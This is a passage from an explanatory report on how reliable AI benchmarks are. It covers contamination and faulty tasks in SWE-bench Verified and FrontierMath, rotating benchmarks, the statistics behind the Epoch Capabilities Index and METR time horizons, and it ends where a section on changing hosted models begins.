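Better scaffolds probably explain part of the remaining gain, though they also make the systems more useful. The effect of memorizing the sound tasks is harder to correct for. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on Pro's public tasks and 17.8% on a private set it was less likely to have seen, but the private tasks may have been harder. It would still be surprising if memorization explained most of a 31-point gain. The safest conclusion is that AI systems became much better at small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects.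 About 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

Small differences between top scores are much less informative. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is about 30 tasks, far fewer than the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty, and changing the scaffold can shift a score by more than that. With 500 tasks, the unpaired margin of error for the difference between two scores is about 5 points.

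The 95% score is even harder to interpret. Only 418 tasks lie outside the group of 82, and a system needs to pass 475 to reach 95%, so it must have passed at least 57 of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible. The score alone doesn't show whether the system remembered the fixes, whether it guessed the hidden requirements, or whether the engineers judged some of the tasks too harshly.

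In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. As with MMLU-Redux, stored item-level data would be enough to calculate that score for older models. METR's maintainers, for example, reviewed patches from runs Epoch had already done. Rescoring would remove the effect of the known faulty tests but could not correct for a model's memory of the remaining tasks.

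## FrontierMath and LiveBench: hiding the questions or replacing them

Anyone can download the questions in MMLU or the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including the companies that collect training data. Benchmark creators have tried two main ways to stop models from learning the answers in advance. Epoch AI withholds most of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding new questions. Both methods make a score more trustworthy on the day of the test, but make it harder for others to check the score or repeat the same test on a later model.

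### Unpublished problems with checkable answers

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). They wrote new problems so that they could not be in any model's training data. In the first tests, the best two of six models solved only 2% of the problems, as Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reports. FrontierMath's creators warned against trusting the ranking of the six, because a single correct answer could change it.

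Mathematicians usually judge a proof by reading it, which is too slow for a benchmark. Every FrontierMath problem therefore has a definite answer that software can check, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit in its next message, and it gets no credit if it reaches a million without submitting.

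The model gets no credit for its reasoning either, so it can get the mark without a proof. Live Science mentions an early problem whose answer a model could guess after running a few simple simulations.

The original 300 problems fall into three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to the kind of research a new doctoral student might do. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder Tier 4 with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these by spending a few weeks on a small research project in their own field, then condensing the result into one question with a checkable answer. By the launch, models had solved only three of the 50, using correct assumptions they had not justified. Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

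### What OpenAI could see

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 problems. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them, for which Epoch agreed to supply only the questions. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

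Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement, which it got only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most contributors had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the contributors, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* called the arrangement an obvious conflict of interest. Another wanted the promise in writing, because breaking a binding commitment would be a bigger legal risk for OpenAI.

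OpenAI had announced that o3 solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. When Epoch tested the model in April 2025, it solved about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports. OpenAI had tested a version from before the public release, and the set of problems had also changed, so we can't tell from the gap whether access to the problems helped.

A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still see what kind of mathematics the benchmark favours and choose training data to match. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this "training on the test task" in other language benchmarks. The developer can also study which problems its models fail.

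The problems that Epoch withheld provide a partial check. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions, and had never received the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company had. GPT-5.4 Pro's results were mixed:

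| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch withheld the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 percentages correspond to 7 of 28 problems and 11 of 20. By an exact test, a difference at least this unlikely would occur by chance about 7% of the time. In Tiers 1–3 the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. The comparison can't show whether OpenAI's access raised scores by 25 points or had no effect.

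An older model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight were among the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen. The Tier 4 results therefore show no sign that OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, but they don't rule out a smaller advantage on the easier tiers.

Keeping a problem secret does not guarantee that its solution is new. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. Epoch allows models to search published mathematics, so the solution was fair, but the problem was easier than its author had thought.

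### Errors in 42% of the problems

Outsiders found the errors in MMLU because they could read the questions. Very few people could read FrontierMath's, which may be one reason its errors lasted so long. QbitAI reports that OpenAI noticed more errors than expected during testing. Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. OpenAI's privileged access, which had raised doubts about the benchmark, also helped expose these errors.

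In May 2026 Epoch posted a notice on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was higher. Epoch released the corrected edition, called v2, on 12 June, after addressing errors in 42% of the original problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
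| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch has published 12 of the v2 problems, including two from Tier 4. It normally leaves the published problems out of its scores, so a Tier 4 score covers 41 problems.

Epoch has to adjust an old score before anyone can compare it with a score on v2. If Epoch has removed a problem, it can leave that problem out of the old model's total. If only the answer key was wrong, it can regrade the old model's answer, provided someone kept it. If the question itself was wrong, the old model has to answer the corrected version.

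For example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original edition, or 38%. Suppose that all seven removed problems were private and that it failed them all. Removing them raises its score to 18 of 41, or 44%, even though its answers haven't changed. If it also failed all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, but could solve every corrected version, it would score 30 of 41, or 73%. Under these assumptions, its v2 score could be anywhere from 44% to 73%, and the original score alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

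Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that models ranked in a similar order on v2 but that scores were "higher across the board". Epoch must therefore have had v2 scores for at least some of the models it had tested before. It did not list them or explain which models it had rerun and which old answers it had regraded. The original edition's results are still available, so people can look up what a model scored in 2025, but measurements of improvement since then should use v2 scores for both the old model and the new one.

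### The last unsolved problem in Tier 4

Tier 4 lasted 14 months. These are some of the best scores along the way:

| Model | Edition | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | v2 | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | v2 | 97.6% |

OpenAI rounded the last figure to 98% and, in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" Tier 4. Epoch agreed that the tier was saturated once Astra had solved the one problem that no earlier model had. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

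The 97.6% figure corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, and Astra did not solve them all in one attempt. QbitAI explains that Epoch counts a problem as solved if any model has ever solved it in any run, so the total can grow with repeated attempts. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total.

The tier can no longer separate the best models. Claude Fable 5's score corresponds to 37 problems, three fewer than Astra's. If Astra solved those same 37 and three more, the models differed on only three problems. With two equally good models, one or the other would win all three 25% of the time. Astra's seven-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is better at this kind of mathematics.

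Progress since July 2025 is much too large for the change of edition to explain. Even if the earliest models had really solved all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, their combined total would have been only 15 of the 43 that remain. Akhtar and colleagues' survey found no sign that keeping questions private delays saturation, and FrontierMath fits that finding.

### Where LiveBench and LiveCodeBench get new questions

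LiveBench bases its questions on material that people publish all the time, such as news articles and research papers. The questions have definite answers, so software can mark them. LiveBench launched in 2024 with plans for monthly updates, although *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* describes the updates as weekly. It withholds the newest questions, so part of the test is always private. It can publish questions after replacing them, so outsiders can check what earlier models had to answer.

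LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. It scores a model by running the program the model wrote and checking the output. Testers can limit the test to problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data, so the training data should not contain solutions to them.

New material helps only if somebody keeps turning it into questions. The *AI Competitions* paper also lists SWE-bench among the frequently updated benchmarks, but SWE-bench Verified kept the same questions.

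### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

Because LiveCodeBench's problems have dates, researchers can also check for contamination by scoring a model separately on problems from before and after its training cutoff. A model that has memorised old solutions should do worse on the newer problems. Jain and colleagues, who created LiveCodeBench, reported such a drop for DeepSeek's coding models on problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews.

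The newer problems may also just be harder. One way to allow for this is to give the same problems to a second model, which finished training before any of them appeared. In this invented example, model A could have seen the older problems in training, while model B could not have seen any of them:

| | 200 older problems | 100 newer problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
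| Model B | 50% | 42% | −8 points |

Model B's loss of 8 points can't come from memory, so it suggests that the newer problems are harder. If they are equally hard for both models, 12 points of model A's loss remain unexplained. Treating the four scores as independent, the standard error of that figure is:

√(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/100) ≈ 0.085

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −5 to 29 points, so the unexplained loss could be due to chance. Researchers could probably narrow the interval with item-level data, since both models answered the same problems. They would still be assuming that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points. That assumption is doubtful, because when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, weaker systems lost slightly more than stronger ones.

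A model can also be contaminated without showing any drop. Contest organisers sometimes reuse old ideas, so a problem published last week may have a solution that has been online for years. The stated cutoff may be wrong, or may not cover newer material the developer added later in training. A large drop that a suitable comparison model does not share is good evidence of contamination, but the absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that a model is clean.

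### The argument that every used test has leaked

*AI Competitions* (2025) is by D. Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle, a company that runs competitions and would benefit if the field adopted the paper's advice. The paper argues that people mostly care how a language model handles tasks it has never seen, whereas traditional tests measure how well a system handles new examples that resemble its training data. A riddle, for example, stops testing reasoning once the answer is known, because recalling the answer is much easier than working it out.

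Nobody outside the developer can be sure which test questions a model has already learned. Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues tested had detailed knowledge of the standard test datasets on Kaggle. They conclude that researchers should treat a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it "over the wire" to a model. By this rule, FrontierMath counts as leaked as soon as Epoch sends the problems to a model on a company's servers, even if the company promises not to store them. LiveBench also counts as leaked, because its questions draw on public material, even if very recent.

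Under this rule, no published, unchanging benchmark can be safe from leaks. Other researchers need the questions to repeat an experiment exactly, but once the questions are released, the next model may be trained on them. Sculley and colleagues think the field should give up exact reproducibility in favor of repeatable procedures, in which researchers keep making new tests in the same way and give each one to many systems at the same time. They would treat the results as a record of that moment.

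Competitions already do this in several ways. In the Konwinski Prize, competitors submit systems that repair software. The organisers freeze the systems for three months and then test them on faults that programmers reported in the meantime. In the CAFA 5 competition, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out. The organisers scored the predictions months later, once biologists had published new results. Kaggle can also run the submitted systems on machines with no internet access, so the hidden questions never reach the developers.

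Even careful organisers can leak the answers by mistake. In a competition to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of the correct answer, so competitors could read the answer from the time stamps.

The rule makes sense for someone designing a new test, but it treats very different risks as equal. Models reproduced solutions from SWE-bench Verified, which had been public for years, but the Tier 4 results showed no sign that OpenAI's models had learned even the FrontierMath solutions the company had. A leak also affects only the models that come after it. When Epoch first sent FrontierMath to six models in 2024, it may have exposed the problems to later models, but this did not make the scores of those six any less reliable.

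Nobody knew the answers to the problems in Epoch's newest benchmark when it began. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the 68 problems, which come from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Of the first five models tested, Astra did best, solving two problems (3%).

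By late October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI (2026) keeps a list of the solutions and compares their dates with models' training cutoffs. All 17 solutions came after June 2026, the latest cutoff of any model it had tested. Models with later cutoffs may have seen some of the solutions, so Epoch will have to treat them differently.

### What it costs to keep replacing questions

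Giving every system the same new questions at the same time allows a fair comparison among those systems, but it doesn't help much in comparing a model with its predecessor. Suppose a model scores 60% in March and its successor scores 65% on new questions in September. To compare them on the same questions, the developer could give the September questions to the old model, if it is still available, or the March questions to the new model, which may have seen them by then. Test designers often address this by keeping some questions, called anchor items, in both editions, but under Sculley and colleagues' rule those items count as already leaked.

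New questions also vary in difficulty, and by chance a small set may be a poor measure of progress. In July 2025 AI systems won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that this revealed little about progress. The five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved, so a system could have improved a great deal without its score changing.

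Larger sets would reduce this problem, but good questions are hard to produce. Eleven mathematicians contributed just ten problems from their unpublished research to First Proof, which ran in February 2026, and kept the solutions encrypted for about a week. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two held up when experts read them. OpenAI estimated that its models had solved at least six, and mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of those.

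Software can't grade proofs like these unless they are written in a formal language such as Lean. The First Proof team later paid experts to spend two days at Harvard grading AI proofs, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Some proofs had flaws that were hard to classify as minor or serious, so the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

Each new edition also adds to the cost of testing old models. Adamczewski and Bloom allow each model $300 per problem, so one attempt at all 68 problems can cost up to $20,400. If Epoch replaced the problems, running ten older models on the new set could cost another $204,000.

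A cheaper option is to run only two or three older models on each new edition, including both weak and strong ones. If they all lose about five points, the new questions are probably harder, and testers can allow for that when they compare other models. The estimate will be rough with so few models, and a model can be used this way only while its developer keeps it available unchanged.

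## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many tests into one scale

When a benchmark is no longer useful, its series of scores can continue if the old test and its replacement share some items, or if some models have been tested on both. Educational testers have long used such links to compare pupils who sat different exam papers. Epoch AI applies the same idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, so that GPT-4 and the models of late 2026 can be compared on one scale.

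### The Rasch model and anchor items

The simplest version of the mathematics is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, β, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
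| Chance of success | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all these chances the same, so the scale has no natural zero. Whoever fits the model has to choose one, for example by setting the average difficulty of the new items to 0. If different people fit two editions of a test separately, the editions will have different zeros, and their ability scores can't be compared until someone works out the shift.

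Anchor items, which appear in both editions of a test, link the two editions' scales. Suppose their average difficulty is 0 on the first scale and −1 on the second, where they look easier because the new items are harder. Since the anchor items haven't changed, −1 on the second scale must equal 0 on the first, and adding 1 converts any score from the second scale to the first. A new model that scores 0.5 on the second scale therefore scores 1.5 on the first. If the best older model scored 1.0 on the first scale, the gain is 0.5.

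Now suppose the anchor items have leaked into the newer models' training data. The newer models do better on them than on equally hard new items, so the anchors look 0.4 easier than they should, with an average difficulty of −1.4. The conversion now adds 1.4, which puts the new model at 1.9, and the reported gain is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The mistake can't be detected from the new model's own score of 0.5, because that score came from new items that hadn't leaked. A broken anchor, such as a SWE-bench task whose old software no longer runs, looks harder than it should, so progress is understated.

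### How Epoch AI connects the benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They treat a whole benchmark roughly as the Rasch model treats one item:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model, C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The formula adds a slope, α_b, to the Rasch model. The slope is large if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because scores then climb quickly once models reach that level, and small if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

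The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty. Models still end up on one scale because their benchmarks overlap. For example, suppose all slopes are 1:

- Model A, from 2023, scores 50% on benchmark X, so its capability equals X's difficulty.
- Model B, from 2024, scores 88% on X and 50% on a harder benchmark, Y. It is 2 units above A, and Y is 2 units harder than X.
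- Model C, from 2026, scores 88% on Y, which puts it 2 units above B.

C is therefore 4 units above A, although they have no test in common. C would be expected to score 98% on X, too close to the ceiling to be worth measuring. The example also shows how an error in one model's result can affect another model's score. If B had seen some of X's items in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, B is really only 1 unit above A and C only 3, so the contamination raised C's score by 1 unit even though C never took X.

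The actual fit uses all such chains at once to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scale has no natural zero, and the slopes mean it has no natural unit either. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would predict the same scores. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

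Epoch has also replaced the original curve-fitting with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the floor or ceiling contain little information. Benchmarks of equal difficulty can still differ in slope. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so a model needs only about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal capability, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve.

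### Values and trend in 2026

These are some of the values in a table that Epoch AI published in early September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
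| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models not trained to do this, the best score has risen by about 6 points a year.

By November the record was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a website that redraws Epoch's data. Epoch refits the whole scale whenever new results arrive, so the difference between this score and September's 162.5 shouldn't be read as five months of progress. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it, because a new benchmark, or new results on an old one, can change the estimated difficulty of the tests used to score it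 years ago.

Small changes of this kind are easy to find. In June, ProPakistani reported Epoch scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In September, both scores were over a point higher, but the gap between them had hardly changed. That gap is much smaller than the width of either interval, so Fable 5's record score was weak evidence that it was the more capable model.

The values in the 2025 paper allow a longer comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 there and GPT-5 had 2.65, so the two fixed points of the present index can serve as anchors:

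ECI ≈ 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81)/(2.65 − 1.81)

By this conversion, GPT-4, at 1.60, would have had an ECI of 125.0, and o1, at 2.28, would have had 141.2. The paper lists 15 notable models besides the two anchors, and their converted scores are all within about 2.3 points of their September 2026 values. This is reassuring because Epoch had changed its statistical method and added many new models in between. The comparison is only approximate, since the paper's scores for some models come from a higher reasoning setting.

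GPT-4's score may have moved further since then. Globaia gives 122 for the March 2023 version, about 4 points below Epoch's September figure. But Epoch's table had 121.9 for the June 2023 version, so Globaia may have mixed up the two versions. Either way, anyone measuring progress with the index should take both scores from the same edition.

### Tests of the scale

Ho and colleagues first checked that the ranking agreed with users' experience, for example by placing GPT-5 above o3, but this check is easy to pass. A better one is to predict a model's score on a benchmark from the three fitted numbers and compare it with the real score. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But these scores had helped to fit the scale, so accuracy on new results is probably lower.

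Ho and colleagues' most convincing test used a measure from outside the index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models that METR had measured and fitted a line from their capability scores to the logarithm of their time horizons. The line accounted for 85% of the variation among the remaining models. They could run the same test with 18 of the individual benchmarks, which accounted for a median of 62%. FrontierMath did better than the index, at 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

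### Objections to a single number

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, an assumption Ho and colleagues accept is false. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In a separate analysis cited in the paper, Greg Burnham of Epoch found that two underlying factors explained most of the variation in scores. One resembled general capability, and he called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

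A single scale can give a useful average, but a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and requires at least two benchmarks in a field before giving a model a score there.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Because the method uses average scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, even with the same questions and answers. Ho and colleagues would have preferred to use results on individual questions, but only averages are available for many benchmarks.

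Those averages also come from different testers. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and takes other results from leaderboards and developers' own reports. Developers can leave out unflattering results or report the ones from their best setup. If a model's true score on WeirdML were 49% and its developer reported 59%, that result alone would suggest an ECI of 150 instead of 145, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Other results dilute the error, but a model can enter the index with only four results. Epoch responds that it publishes its own test results, and uses independent leaderboards, whatever the outcome. This should reduce the bias, but it doesn't address developers training their models to do well on particular kinds of benchmark, a problem Epoch acknowledges.

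The weakest part of the scale is the link between distant generations. Few people run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark, where it would score close to zero, or a 2026 model on a 2023 benchmark, where it would score close to the maximum. Comparing the two therefore depends on the models in between. In the September table, the 90% interval is about 9 points wide for the first GPT-4 and about 18 for Meta's LLaMA-7B, compared with typically 4 to 6 for newer models. The scale is also uncertain for very hard benchmarks. When nearly every model fails a test, the results don't show whether it is hard or almost impossible, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests.

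When Epoch launched the index, it left out models from before 2023. A reader of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, thought this was a mistake, because extending the series backwards with already saturated tests would have been a good way to show that it could keep working once today's tests were saturated. Epoch later extended its data to December 2021, but advises caution with any estimate from before 2023.

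Developers can also make private versions of the scale. *Epoch AI*, a third-party set of notes, describes how Anthropic adapted the method to include hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Although both scales use the same equation, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the notes, because too few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones.

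### Whether progress has sped up

A long series is most useful for measuring the rate of progress, which can't be determined from one model's position alone. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best scores over time and estimated from the data where they met. The break came in April 2024, and the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first. A later Epoch analysis estimated growth at about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after it.

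The researchers used simulated data to test how reliably their procedure detects such a break. It usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations where there was none. The historical break therefore needs other evidence, and three other measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*, including METR's time horizons, offer some support. These measures are not fully independent evidence because they lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

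The choice of models can affect the result as much as the choice of tests. In November 2026 METR assessed Anthropic's progress using the company's own version of the index. As Globaia reports, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, or 1.9 times as fast. Adding other companies' models reduced the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025 and later caught up, or that other companies' earlier models may have been more closely tuned to the benchmarks. In the first case 1.4 is closer to the truth, and in the second it is too low. Index scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because each model's single score combines general capability with preparation for the tests.

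### Adding new items to an existing scale

Epoch's method lets old scores change so that later evidence can correct them. Another option is to fix the difficulty of the anchor items permanently, which testers call fixed-parameter calibration. In the earlier example, the anchors would stay at 0 and the fit would place the new model directly at 1.5, without anyone having to recalculate old scores. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, credit Habba and colleagues (2026) with a version of this for language models that uses several dimensions of ability and allows new datasets and models to be added without recalibration. However, fixing the anchors makes mistakes in the original estimates permanent, and leaked anchors would still inflate a new model's score.

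Wang and colleagues go further and generate new items when the old ones run out. The items cover four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and sticking to a correct answer when a user pushes back. Each behaviour has its own Rasch scale. An item combines a basic request with up to three additions that make it harder, such as a length limit or a role-playing frame.

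To build a scale, the researchers have nine reference models answer each candidate item 40 times. They keep the items that at least one model passes between 20% and 80% of the time, then estimate the items' difficulties and the models' abilities together. Two estimation methods put the items in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.991 for every behaviour.

A new model first takes items from this bank, with their difficulties held fixed. If the model is too strong or too weak for these items, a search program looks for new combinations that it passes about half the time. Such items are the most informative because, in the Rasch model, the information from one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. An item at 50% therefore gives about as much information as five items at 95%. The nine reference models then answer the new items too, which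 places those items on the existing scale.

That last step gets harder as models improve. Suppose a new model is 3 units above the strongest reference model. On items that the new model passes half the time, the reference model would pass about 5% of the time, or roughly twice in 40 attempts. If the gap were 5 units, the reference model would most likely pass none, and its results would show only that the item was very hard. A long series would therefore need stronger reference models from time to time, and the old ones would have to stay available long enough to overlap with them.

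The Duolingo English Test is a larger example of a changing item bank. It continually adds automatically generated questions, and refitting its whole history at every update takes a lot of computing. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, fit each quarter's data separately, then link the quarters through the items they share.

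Jewsbury and colleagues designed their linking to resist a few bad anchors. Suppose four anchor items give shifts of 1, 1, 1 and 2.6 between the two scales, because one item has leaked. The average is 1.4, the same error as in the earlier example, but the median is 1. Jewsbury and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this idea. They first repeatedly remove the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors. Then they compare the curves that relate ability to expected score on each remaining anchor, using a formula that limits the influence of large disagreements. They also solve the link 200 times for each quarter, with different plausible values for the items, so that the final estimates include uncertainty about the link.

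The trial covered four quarters, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. The researchers compared the results with a single fit to all the data. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.998 for item difficulty and 0.991 for discrimination on a logarithmic scale. The estimated uncertainties also agreed well, with correlations of 0.970 for difficulty and 0.920 for discrimination.

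This is strong evidence that separate fits can reproduce a joint one, given enough data. Language models are a much harder case because there are only hundreds of them, not hundreds of thousands, and many come from the same few developers. Robust linking also assumes that most anchors are sound. If a new generation of models has trained on the whole anchor set, every shift is wrong in the same direction, and the median is no better than the average. A joint fit would contain the same error, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

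### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon series is a second way to build a long scale. It resembles the Rasch model, except that each task's difficulty comes from the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(log H − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Because difficulty is measured by how long people take, new models can't change it, and the results are in units of time, which are easier to understand than ECI points.

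The ECI and the time horizon have moved together. When Epoch launched the ECI, it estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, or 2.8 doublings a year. That would correspond to about 14 ECI points a year, which matches Epoch's measured trend.

Although METR's horizons are based on human times, revisions to its tasks in January 2026 and to its modelling in March changed the estimates for models it had already tested. The March correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of 129 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress, which is enough to reorder models released in the same season. It affects the long-term trend much less. If the newest model in a three-year series lost 20% and the oldest lost nothing, the doubling time would lengthen only to about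 134 days. Ho and colleagues used METR's data from before both revisions, so their formula for converting capability scores into hours would need to be refitted.

The series is also running out of long tasks. By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To extend the scale, METR needs tasks that take skilled people several days, and must either pay people to do them or estimate how long they would take. Epoch can extend its index by adding any harder benchmark that enough models have taken, but it then has to estimate the benchmark's difficulty from the models' own results.

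## GPT-4 and its successors: hosted models that change or are withdrawn

Researchers can run an old model on new tests only while it stays available and unchanged, and for a hosted model that depends on the developer. The issue drew wide attention in the summer of 2023, when many users of OpenAI's GPT-4 believed it was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the same questions.

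### The March and June versions compared

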